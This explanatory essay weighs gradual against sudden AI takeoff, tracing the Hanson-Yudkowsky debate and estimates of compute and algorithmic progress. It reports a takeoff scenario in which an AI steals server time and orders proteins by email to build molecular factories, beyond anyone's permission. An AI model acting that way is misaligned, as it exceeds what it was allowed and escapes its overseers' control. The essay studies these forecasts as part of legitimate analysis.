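# Gradual industrial development or a single self-rewriting AI: the evidence on takeoff speed since 2002

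## What is the difference between a gradual and a sudden takeoff?

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability. A sudden, or hard, takeoff lasts hours to months, and AI drives it by improving itself with little further human input. A gradual takeoff takes years, with large visible effects on the world before the most powerful systems exist. Many authors use "fast" and "slow" for roughly the same distinction.

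Both pictures of takeoff include recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps produce better AI, which is then better at producing the next. They differ on where this happens. Around 2002, some theorists expected it to happen inside a single program, the first able to understand and rewrite its own code, which one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called a "seed AI". The systems people use in 2026 came instead from an industry of companies, chip factories, power stations and thousands of researchers, in which AI now does part of the research.

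### How a company makes a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts its training data well. *Understanding AI*, a plain-language introduction, compares training to a loop that nudges the numbers on each pass.

Before a company commits to a big training run, it runs experiments to decide what to train and how. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. The engineers write the code, watch runs for crashes, look for bugs and assemble data. The main training run comes next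 and can take months. The company then tests the new model and sells access to it, and its own staff use the model to help develop the next one, often before the public has seen it. One employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

In today's industry, AI self-improvement happens when a model helps people prepare a new training run, and most of the gain arrives with the next model. The current model does not edit its own parameters. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that the older vision of a single intelligence improving itself was right about something essential but wrong about the mechanism.

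Every stage uses computing power, or "compute", and it helps to distinguish three kinds. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Experimental compute is the computing power a company uses for research runs whose results it does not release as products. Inference compute is the computing power needed to run a trained model, whether the model is answering a customer or doing research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%.

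Better methods can substitute for more chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so if a level that used to take 100 units now takes 50, efficiency has doubled. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

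Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it can afford 400 units, and better methods have cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third. It could now remake last year's model with about 33 units. A run using all 400 units is equivalent to 400 × 3 = 1,200 of last year's units, so effective compute has grown twelvefold even though the company bought only four times as much compute.

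Those rates are fairly close to historical estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010, and gains from better methods of about three times a year, with some estimates as high as ten. Multiplying the two rates assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, but they discuss evidence that many improvements help mainly in very large training runs. A company that stopped buying chips might therefore also lose part of the threefold yearly gain from better methods.

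### Four questions inside "takeoff speed"

People who argue about takeoff speed often mean different things by it. One is duration, which depends on when the measurement starts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, lists a slow takeoff as taking decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A three-month takeoff is therefore "moderate" for Bostrom but hard by the definition above.

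In a 2023 forecast, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff from an earlier point. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used a test based only on economic growth. As reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a slow takeoff means that world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year.

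Whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps is a separate question from how fast it is. Astral Codex Ten compares smooth but fast progress to Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it, yet the slope is steep. Davidson's central guess was that AI able to do all jobs would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that takes about three years and eight months. If AI researchers speed up progress so that each twelvefold gain takes three months, it takes eleven months. Ability can follow effective compute along the same curve in both cases, with no jumps. Progress could also be slow but uneven, leaping ahead with each new method, nearly stopping for years in between, and taking two decades overall.

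Whether a takeoff looks smooth also depends on what one plots. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, splits the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts at 1% of world output and triples every year, it adds 2% of today's world output in the first year, which hardly anyone would notice, and 162% in the fifth. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but anyone watching only GDP would see several years of little change and then a sudden jump.

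Descriptions of takeoff sometimes combine its speed with the number of projects involved. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, describes the old dispute as one between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous, distributed acceleration. Astral Codex Ten describes one school as expecting AI's rise to be "gradual, multipolar, and potentially survivable" and the other as expecting it to be "sudden, singular, and catastrophic". These properties need not occur together. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, sees two or maybe three labs consolidating into an oligopoly at the frontier but still argues that self-improvement will not produce a fast takeoff. And if a powerful new method leaked, a dozen companies could take off suddenly and at the same time.

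The last distinction is what causes the speed-up. A company's models might improve twice as fast because it bought chips twice as fast, or because AI was doing much of its research. The two could look identical on a chart of test scores, but a speed-up from buying chips ends when the money or the electricity runs out. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" only if progress is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI's own research work, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, plausibly explains the difference. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating this at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as before,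 ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

The distinction between AI and outside inputs is less clear for chips, because better models bring in more revenue, which buys chips for building still better models. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an economic feedback loop, separate from the one in which AI improves its own methods, and expect it to be slower.

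### From assistance to explosion

"Recursive self-improvement" is also used inconsistently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* notes that the term often means research with no human intervention. Others apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, a definition that covers most technologies. To avoid this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues base their analysis on a set of narrower definitions.

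The mildest case is a feedback loop, in which a process's outputs later become its inputs, as when AI assists research. AISI describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Programmers have long used a similar loop, using computers to design better computers.

Cunningham and colleagues define a much higher threshold, R&D automatability, at which AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people after that point because of regulation or slowness to change. Full automation is the further step in which AI actually drives the whole process. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* doubts that it will arrive as one recognizable event.

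Automating AI research could matter so much because software copies easily. Thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Astral Codex Ten quotes an illustration of where they would come from. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a tenth of the compute used for a very large training run might afterwards run 100 million AI researchers. If the next doubling in software quality needed four million researcher-years, they would finish it in weeks. This assumes they could all work at once without waiting for experiments, chips or each other, which many people doubt.

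Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress that keeps speeding up while human labor, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Fully automating research could make progress faster without causing this. A company's pace might jump fivefold when it automates all its research, then fall as the easy ideas run out and each further improvement takes more work than the automated researchers can add. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the two effects separately. It first argues that automated researchers would make progress much faster, then examines whether the feedback from better AI would outweigh diminishing returns. Self-sustaining acceleration also doesn't require full automation, since the definition only requires human labor to stay constant. It need not last, either. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which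 AI speeds up one part of the work until another part holds everything back.

The strongest term is "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that once an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues give the phrase a strict mathematical sense, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. If successive doublings of ability take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3 (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), progress also speeds up forever, but the total time has no limit, so ability never becomes infinite. Since nothing physical becomes infinite, the strict sense can only describe the shape of a curve for as long as the trend lasts. GovAI uses the phrase more loosely to mean years of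 AI progress happening in months or less, which is much closer to a hard takeoff.

### What each picture leads one to expect

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds very powerful AI. The two sides should therefore expect different things from data that already exist or soon will.

| Measurement | Gradual takeoff | Hard takeoff |
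|---|---|---|
| Compute | Ability rises roughly in step with training and experimental compute, and slows when they do | Ability climbs steeply on chips the project already has |
| Capability | Scores follow a trend, possibly a steepening one, with useful systems at every stage | Modest systems for a long time, then a leap far above the trend |
| Leads between developers | Rivals match the leader within months | One project pulls away and the others cannot catch up |
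| Research speed | AI's help builds up over years while people and chips still limit the pace | Little speed-up until some threshold, then each generation comes much sooner than the last |

These are the pure cases, and Davidson's forecast combines features from both columns. As in a gradual takeoff, AI is useful early, attracts heavy investment and improves continuously. Once AI takes over research, however, software improves far faster than the supply of chips grows, as in a sudden takeoff. Someone who collected data only from the early years could easily mistake this for a gradual takeoff, though the same data would still be evidence against a seed AI that appears without precursors.

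Capability scores can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing code against a measurable target, from the broad abilities that affect most economic output. Narrow abilities alone could speed up AI research. Benchmark scores in programming and mathematics would then start rising much faster while most of the economy changed little, and people tracking benchmarks would disagree with people tracking economic output about whether a takeoff had begun.

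Research speed is the measure most central to the dispute, and outsiders can see very little of it. Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen secretly inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them. Even invited investigators can publish only part of what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies and outside groups track simpler quantities, including how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labor. If a company's compute bill kept growing while its researchers did less of the experimental work themselves, that would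 be evidence of automation that benchmark scores can't provide.

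## What did the theory of a self-rewriting AI predict, and how have its predictions fared?

### From Good's argument to a plan

The idea that AI could take off by improving itself goes back to I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself, and those could design better ones still.

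Good's argument gives no timetable, and an explosion follows only if the improvements stay large. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages only a further 5%, and the gains keep halving. However many successors follow, none will be more than about 21% better than the first machine. The argument also starts with a machine that is already more intelligent than any person. Good thought that building one would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. He considered it more likely than not, according to doc.surf's *technological singularity*, that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

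Yudkowsky proposed a lower starting point, a seed AI that would begin below human ability. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target for finishing one, but preferred 2005. He meant these dates as a deadline, because he feared that nanotechnological weapons might destroy humanity first. He doubted that a private project could move fast enough. His plan called for an open-source effort and a commercial AI industry, which would start by selling tools that help programmers write and debug software. The final program would run on rented supercomputers.

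This plan looks more like the AI industry of 2026 than its replacement does. By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added a note calling much of the document obsolete. He now thought a seed AI might need fewer resources, and the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit where he worked, intended to have a private research team build it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes a 2001 forecast that the team's "final-stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The original passage presented this as only a guess, heavily dependent on funding. The whole range has now passed, and the project produced nothing like the predicted system.

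Yudkowsky expected people to do most of the early work by hand. In the mailing-list message *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed coding a concept for "three billiard balls", working up to "number", then deleting "three" and checking whether the program could form the concept again. He guessed that it could learn tic-tac-toe at around this point. Much later, the program would write its own machine code, and from then on people would mostly teach it instead of programming it.

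The same message defines a hard takeoff as self-improvement that doesn't halt until the AI has passed human intelligence by a wide margin, however long that takes. Yudkowsky thought the process would probably begin well before the AI matched people overall, and he wanted the work on making it benevolent finished by then.

### Why rewriting one's own code was supposed to be different

People have long used tools to make better tools without causing an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2002) explains why a seed AI should behave differently in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* by distinguishing the process that makes improvements from the store of things it improves. Evolution works on genes, and human brains work on culture. Both stores grow faster and faster because new pieces combine with old ones. But the process of evolution didn't improve as genes accumulated, and a physicist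 today has roughly the same brain as a physicist in 1700, with much more knowledge to draw on.

Yudkowsky calls these processes "weakly" self-improving. A seed AI would be "strongly" self-improving, because improving its design would also make it better at designing. In a mailing-list exchange, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested comparing a human brain, whose basic learning rules are fixed, with one that could add new neurotransmitters and one that could replace its neurons altogether. In *Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) counted ordinary human learning as weak self-improvement and both kinds of brain redesign as strong.

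The AI industry of 2026 falls somewhere between weak and strong self-improvement. When a company uses one model to help develop the next, the model helping gets better with every generation. But the work also depends on people, who don't, and on chips, which improve at the pace of the semiconductor industry.

Even strong self-improvement can stop early. An optimizing compiler, a program that turns source code into efficient machine instructions, can make its own code run faster. The faster compiler then finds the same improvements as before, so the process ends after one round. The process continues only if each round lets the program find enough new improvements to reach the next. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes, where the arrangement matters rather than the force of the first fall.

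His 2002 chapter describes a long approach to that point. At first the AI helps no more than a compiler does. Then it makes occasional small contributions, and later it takes over a significant part of the programming while people's creativity still drives almost all progress. After that, people and AI make the same kinds of improvement, but people are better at it. Today's research agents fit the middle of this sequence quite well.

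Yudkowsky expected AI to improve quickly once it was more advanced, and he saw no reason for it to stay near the human level for long, given its advantages. He thought programming would suit an AI unusually well. He compared human programmers, who have no natural sense for code, to blind painters, and thought an AI built with such a sense might beat them before it matched people at anything else. An AI could also run on faster hardware, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second while a chip performs billions of steps. And it could add more of that hardware. By his figures, our ancestors took five million years to increase their relative prefrontal capacity sixfold, while computing power that doubled every 18 months would grow as much in 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might also raise the money to buy hundreds of times more computing power at once.

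Yudkowsky was more cautious about speed in 2002 than the theory's reputation suggests. He wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would then go. Early on, the programmers would do nearly all the improving, and progress might be slower than exponential. Years of modest AI assistance are therefore compatible with the chapter. Its account of how people would reach general intelligence is easier to test. Yudkowsky later wrote on his personal website that he no longer considered that account useful for building AI, and he declared everything he had written up to and including 2002 "completely obsolete". But the central claims about takeoff reappeared in 2008, so it's fair to judge them by what happened next.

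### Hanson's alternative

The economist Robin Hanson had been making the main objections for a decade by then. In a 1998 exchange, he argued that people make the big, easy improvements first, which offsets the advantage of getting smarter. He also argued that a whole economy improves together, mostly through many small improvements, and questioned why an isolated program would find a long run of big, easy ones.

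Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, replied that past growth was a poor guide because no other process in nature consists of a thing improving itself. He expected sharp jumps separated by bottlenecks. In his view, each gain in intelligence either is enough to produce the next or isn't, and he thought it unlikely that a self-improving program would fall exactly on the boundary between the two and grow slowly.

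Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the argument again in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias and met for a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the texts. The timescale of "weeks or hours" comes from this debate. Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local rise, in which one AI would leave everything else behind. In his typical scenario, which he called "a brain in a box in a basement", a small programming team combines published ideas with a few new insights of its own and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. According to Garfinkel, when Hanson asked how big the jump could be, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output might plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once the AI had the right nanotechnology.

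Hanson also expected fast growth. The world economy now takes about two decades to double, and he thought machine intelligence could cut this to somewhere between a month and a year. But he denied that a single project would capture the gains. Suppose one company invents a better vision component and another a better planner. Hanson expected them to sell these to each other, or a third company to buy both, so that most of the progress inside any one system would come from outside it. Yudkowsky thought an improvement would mostly fit only the AI that had made it, so the gains would compound in one place. Much of the debate was therefore about whether AI projects would be able to share their work.

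Yudkowsky also gave reasons why a basement team might succeed. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, the simple process of natural selection produced human minds, and what he took to be a small difference in brain architecture separates people from chimpanzees, who do no science. Garfinkel considers these reasons much too weak for such an extreme prediction, which seems right. They suggest that a compact design for intelligence exists, but not that it is easy to find, and natural selection needed an enormous amount of trial and error to find one.

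### Returns on reinvested intelligence

The most careful statement of the theory came five years later. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and whether it can keep reinvesting those gains. The philosopher David Chalmers had already stated one version of the requirement that Good's argument left out: an increase in intelligence has to produce an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

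Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Any number above one means growth, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, each neutron would have led to an average of 0.9946 new ones, and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

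So the length of each cycle matters as well as the return. An AI company that invests its profits in new chip factories waits years for the benefit, while an AI that finds a better algorithm might use it the same day. The uranium example shows why so much depends on whether software can improve without new hardware, though Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent.

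He then describes three possibilities. In a "fizzle", returns shrink so quickly that reinvestment adds almost nothing. If the gain equals the base-10 logarithm of the work put in, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3. Adding those 3 units to the next effort raises the gain to 3.0013, and further rounds barely change it. In "combustion", a view he attributes to Hanson, reinvestment returns slightly more than was put in, as in the world economy. AI would gradually make up a larger share of that economy and speed it up, and no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction.

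In the "explosion", which is Yudkowsky's own view, an AI rewrites its software and buys or steals time on large numbers of servers. By the time it runs out of these quick gains, it can design proteins, order them from laboratories by email and use them to build molecular factories, which then make faster processors. As evidence that returns don't shrink too fast, he notes that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits this is "incredibly oversimplified". He ends the paper by calling the size of the returns an open problem and asking for formal models that historical data could refute, a more modest position than he had taken in 2008.

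### Scoring the predictions

A scorecard published in 2023 rated each testable claim in the debate by how much the following 15 years would have surprised someone who believed it. Hanson scored slightly better. Several readers disputed individual scores, and both men were wrong on some questions.

Hanson was most clearly right about computing power. Yudkowsky estimated that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. He expected better algorithms to matter most and thought large amounts of hardware were unnecessary, though he didn't rule out that a big agency might use them. Hanson said AI succeeds when "hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". In 2012 AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom, did almost exactly that by using graphics chips to train a much bigger neural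 network than had been practical before. Training runs have grown rapidly since.

Some readers objected that researchers in 2008 wouldn't have known what to do with modern chips, but could have got a long way on their own machines if they'd had the papers describing modern methods. This is a fair point about the value of ideas, and the fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 also shows how much compute better methods can save. But researchers made those savings in an industry with huge amounts of compute to experiment on. In 2021 Yudkowsky blamed the dependence on compute on the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", not on a basic fact about computer science. That may be true, and it would leave open the claim that a clever enough designer could manage with a desktop. But it also makes that claim nearly impossible to test until someone does it.

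Yudkowsky was right to doubt hand-built knowledge. Cyc is a project to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts about the world one at a time, and it now has about 25 million. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing. To test this, he proposed replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what the system could still do. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little knowledge or the wrong kind, and today's language models don't use it.

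Hanson's reason for liking Cyc has held up better than Cyc itself. He thought an AI would need a great deal of what human civilization has learned, while Yudkowsky expected a good architecture to do without much of it. In 2017 Yudkowsky claimed a success for his view when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for fast progress in narrow tools. DeepMind's later program for the more complicated game StarCraft II did start from human games, and companies train language models on much of what people have written. Human knowledge turned out to be very useful, though the models learn it from text and don't need people to type in facts, as Cyc did.

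The disagreement over general and specialised methods is harder to judge. Hanson expected AI to need many separate tools and thousands of small insights. Yudkowsky argued that a system able to match people in a field like biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. Since then, one design, the transformer, has spread through language, speech and image processing, and a single language model can do a very wide range of tasks. Yudkowsky later said that the outcome was even further from Hanson's view than his own view had been. That is reasonable as a description of the general direction, but he never clearly predicted that one simple architecture would generalise so widely.

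But in 2002 Yudkowsky had blamed AI's failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind intelligence. He counted neural networks among the standalone tools that might help early in a project but couldn't replace a carefully designed system of specialised parts. Deep learning combines a fairly simple training method with very large amounts of data and compute, so it is close to what he warned against. Garfinkel notes that Hanson "very clearly" wasn't imagining anything like deep learning either, though Hanson's emphasis on compute and content fits the record better.

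The prediction about team size has failed so far. In 2005 Yudkowsky was recruiting for a project that he thought a few brilliant people might complete with a better theory. Thousands of people now work on frontier AI. Whether progress comes from a few big ideas or many small ones is less settled. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3. Skeptics replied that the transformer was a simple idea, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in its much greater training compute. Neither account closely resembles the small project Yudkowsky had in mind.

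Whether AI projects can share improvements matters most to the dispute over local and shared growth, and the scorecard put Hanson well ahead on this question. In 2008 every AI project seemed to have its own architecture, and Yudkowsky expected this to keep improvements from spreading. He argued that even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts of an apple, and that their thoughts would be "written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many confusing forms and then settle on a standard. AI did settle on one, the transformer, and a better way of training transformers can now help almost everyone in the field.

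Models' learned knowledge and skills are harder to share than methods. Averaging the parameters of two networks can merge their abilities, but usually only if both started from the same partly trained model, and companies mostly train each new generation from scratch. One model can also learn from another's written output. Hanson was clearly right about methods but only partly right about learned content. Easy sharing makes it less likely that one project will get far ahead of the others, though a company could still do so by keeping an important method secret.

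Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which kind of machine intelligence would come first. Hanson thought simulations of scanned human brains were slightly more likely than hand-written AI, while Yudkowsky favored AI. Brain simulations still look about as distant as they did in 2008, but this counts only a little in Yudkowsky's favor because both men were very uncertain about dates.

Yudkowsky has acknowledged part of the mismatch. In a 2021 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued" to Hanson. He took this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than his confident predictions. But it also means that AI became widely useful without first learning to rewrite itself, which is roughly what people who predicted a gradual takeoff expected. Yudkowsky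 still expected an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann to take off, and none of the predictions scored here involved a system that capable.

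## How much of AI progress has come from computing power and how much from better methods?

Hanson expected AI to advance mainly as hardware got cheaper, while Yudkowsky expected most progress to come from better ideas. Since then, hardware has become much cheaper and methods have improved a great deal. How much each contributed matters to the case for a hard takeoff, because an AI that improved itself within weeks would have to run mostly on existing chips and so would depend on better methods.

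### The growth of training compute

Training compute is easy to estimate for a model whose size and training data are public. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations.

*Data on AI Models* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more money. Over 15 years, that rate multiplies compute by more than four billion. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a slightly higher rate for frontier language models. Their training compute has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000 times in total. Developers achieved this with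 more and better chips and longer training runs.

These averages apply less reliably to the last two years. Cunningham and colleagues warn that there is little data on the training compute of models since 2024. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reported that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If that is right, something other than bigger training runs explains much of the recent improvement.

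### Measuring what compute doesn't explain

Researchers can't measure better methods directly, so they usually estimate their contribution as the part of AI progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. Economists estimate productivity growth the same way, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain, and call it the Solow residual. The simplest version for AI is C = A × T, where C is ability, T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If models have improved as much as they would have with the old methods and 20 times the compute, but compute rose only fivefold, researchers attribute the remaining factor of four to better methods.

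The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia or a collection of news articles. Their starting point was a known formula for a model's prediction error:

error = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The researchers then treated newer models as if N and D were larger than they were, by a factor that grows each year, and looked for the growth rate that best fitted the results. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving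 time ran from about 5 to 14 months.

This covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason and carry out tasks.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a more practical measure of ability, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the methods within each family were nearly the same. Their results imply that each doubling of training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

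If each doubling of compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%, compute growth of 4.5 times a year should roughly double the horizon each year. But from 2019 to 2025 the horizon grew more than threefold a year. Compute alone would have had to grow nearly 14 times a year to produce that, so better methods must have contributed the equivalent of about a threefold increase in compute each year. The paper's own estimate, from somewhat different data, is 3.5 times a year. That estimate includes some gains from post-training, but it depends heavily on those two model families, and its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37.

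Ho revised the estimate upward in the February 2026 article. Ho's best guess for all of training, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

The range is so wide because the data are poor. One approach is to find models that reach the same score with less and less compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, methods would improve by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. The 2024 paper's statistical approach avoids such absurd results, but it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. A simpler comparison supports the lower half of Ho's range. gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025,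 easily beats GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, although both took the same amount of compute to train. Epoch AI calculates that improvements of this kind amount to a factor of two to five a year.

Some of the highest estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach a given level and found a gain of about 60 times a year by one weighting. Developers can lower that figure through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using 3% of the compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so catch-up progress can be very fast without the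 best models improving any faster.

### Splitting the growth

Gains from compute and methods multiply each other, so we can divide the credit fairly by counting doublings, or taking logarithms. Compute growth of 4.5 times a year is 2.17 doublings, and a threefold yearly gain from methods is 1.58. Together they make 3.75 doublings of effective compute a year, 58% of which come from compute.

If methods improve tenfold a year, that is 3.32 doublings, and compute's share falls to 40%. If they improve 3.5-fold, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, compute's share is 55%. Ho's full range of 2 to 50 puts it anywhere from 68% down to 28%. We therefore can't tell from the data which has contributed more, though neither looks negligible.

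Ho and colleagues found nearly the same split for 2014 to 2023. They estimated that physical compute had grown about a millionfold and that better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by another 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounted for 58% of the combined growth. When they instead split the reduction in the models' prediction errors, they attributed between 60% and 95% of it to compute.

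These percentages don't show how fast effective compute would grow if the supply of new chips stopped, because better methods might not have arrived, or helped as much, without the growth in compute.

### Methods that need more compute

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart. If methods had become ten times more efficient each year, they would have improved about a million times over that period. As Epoch AI observes, the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

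Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the gains by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

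They then compared the transformer with the LSTM at different scales. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Neither design changed between the two comparisons, so the transformer's advantage grew only because the training runs got bigger.

Extending those trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to an early form of the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A second change also became more valuable with scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI had recommended spending most extra compute on bigger models, but in 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction saved another factor of 3.7, and that the other improvements they counted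 saved a factor of 2.6. The total is about 3,360, equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year since 2012. Measured in logarithms, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that total. A researcher with a very small compute budget would have gained only about 20-fold from better methods over the same period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

The measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. If developers keep using the same kind of modern transformer and only train it with more compute each year, its efficiency appears to rise 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant at twice that of a plainer transformer. Much of what looks like steady progress from new ideas could come from a couple of old ideas whose benefits increase as training runs grow.

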